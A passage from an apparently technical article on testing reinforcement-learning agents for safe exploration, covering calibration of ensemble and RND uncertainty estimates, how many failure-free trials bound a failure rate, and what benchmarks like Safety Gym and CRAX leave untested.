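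Lawal and colleagues directly tested 12 methods, including ensembles, in unfamiliar conditions, though on engineering predictions instead of agents. The conditions included concrete older than any in the training data and a new type of engine fault. The methods were meant to give 95% intervals. In the most unfamiliar conditions, the intervals from the 11 methods that always gave one contained only 40% to 75% of outcomes on average. The remaining method declined to answer in 85% of cases. An agent could decline by handing control to a mentor, but if it did so this often, it would explore very little.

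A world model can also misjudge its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) found that the variance predicted by one common type of world model was not well calibrated, and added a separate ensemble to estimate uncertainty.

The recent evidence for RND is more theoretical. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for infinitely wide networks, RND's squared error behaves like the variance of an ensemble. An RND network with four outputs corresponds to an ensemble of five, apart from a constant factor. This supports using RND in place of an ensemble to save compute, but real networks are finite, and even a perfect match would reproduce an ensemble's errors of scale. RND's error is also in arbitrary units, so a developer can't use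 it to give a 90% interval for a stopping distance without first comparing it with real prediction errors. The towel experiments of Xu and colleagues showed that alarms built on such signals are fragile in new conditions.

### How many trials are enough

A series of trials without a failure does not show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is:

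*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* clean trials, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, and 0.01% takes about 30,000. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 trials.

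The trials must be independent, so 3,000 steps in one corridor don't count as 3,000 trials. Singh counted only stretches of recording that didn't overlap, which left 20 from ten recordings. Twenty trials without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 14%. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. An agent can meet a hazard for the first time only once, so each trial of the new-hazard test has to start from a copy of the agent saved before it met the hazard, and the hazards should vary.

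When testing for harm during learning, each independent trial is an entire training run. To claim that fewer than 0.1% of training runs cause a serious accident, a tester would need about 3,000 runs without one. One of the simpler CRAX runs took 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 3,000 would take about 27 days. This is feasible in a simulator but not on a physical robot, where a safety claim also has to rely on margins, backup controllers and other evidence.

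### What current benchmarks leave out

Safety Gym has 18 environments in which a robot has to reach a goal, press buttons or push a box without entering dangerous areas or hitting obstacles. The layout changes with every run. Its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), adds tasks with speed limits and scores agents by reward and by cost relative to a limit. CRAX builds on both and also measures excess cost during training. *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a related benchmark, could be used to study safe exploration during training but does not cover it.

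The Real-World RL suite covers other difficulties, such as delays, faulty sensors and changes in a robot's body. It counts violations of each safety constraint separately. The table compares these benchmarks with the five tests.

| Test | Safety Gym and CRAX | Real-World RL suite |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless random screen | No | Partly: it adds random inputs, but the agent can't control them |
| Dangerous random area | No: some obstacles move, but no area makes the robot's own movements random | Partly: it adds noise to actions everywhere, not in one area |
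| Harmless new room | No: layouts change, but their parts are familiar | No |
| New hazard | Partly: harder CRAX levels add new kinds of hazard, but agents train on them before scoring | Partly: it changes the physics after training, but mainly measures reward |
| Familiar hazard | Yes, but without tracking surprise | Partly: the constraints stay the same, but its basic agents ignore them |

A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can tell harmless novelty from danger. Testers can fill some of the gaps with Safety Gym's tool for building environments. They could leave moving obstacles out of training and add them afterwards as a new hazard. For harmless novelty, they could add fragile-looking vases that the robot may touch without penalty, as one of the existing tasks does.

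The random screen is harder to add because it requires an agent that learns from images. In five of the eight CRAX tasks, no agent learned a useful policy from images, including agents that ignored safety. For such tasks, a tester could start by adding a few random numbers to the agent's inputs and a button that changes them.
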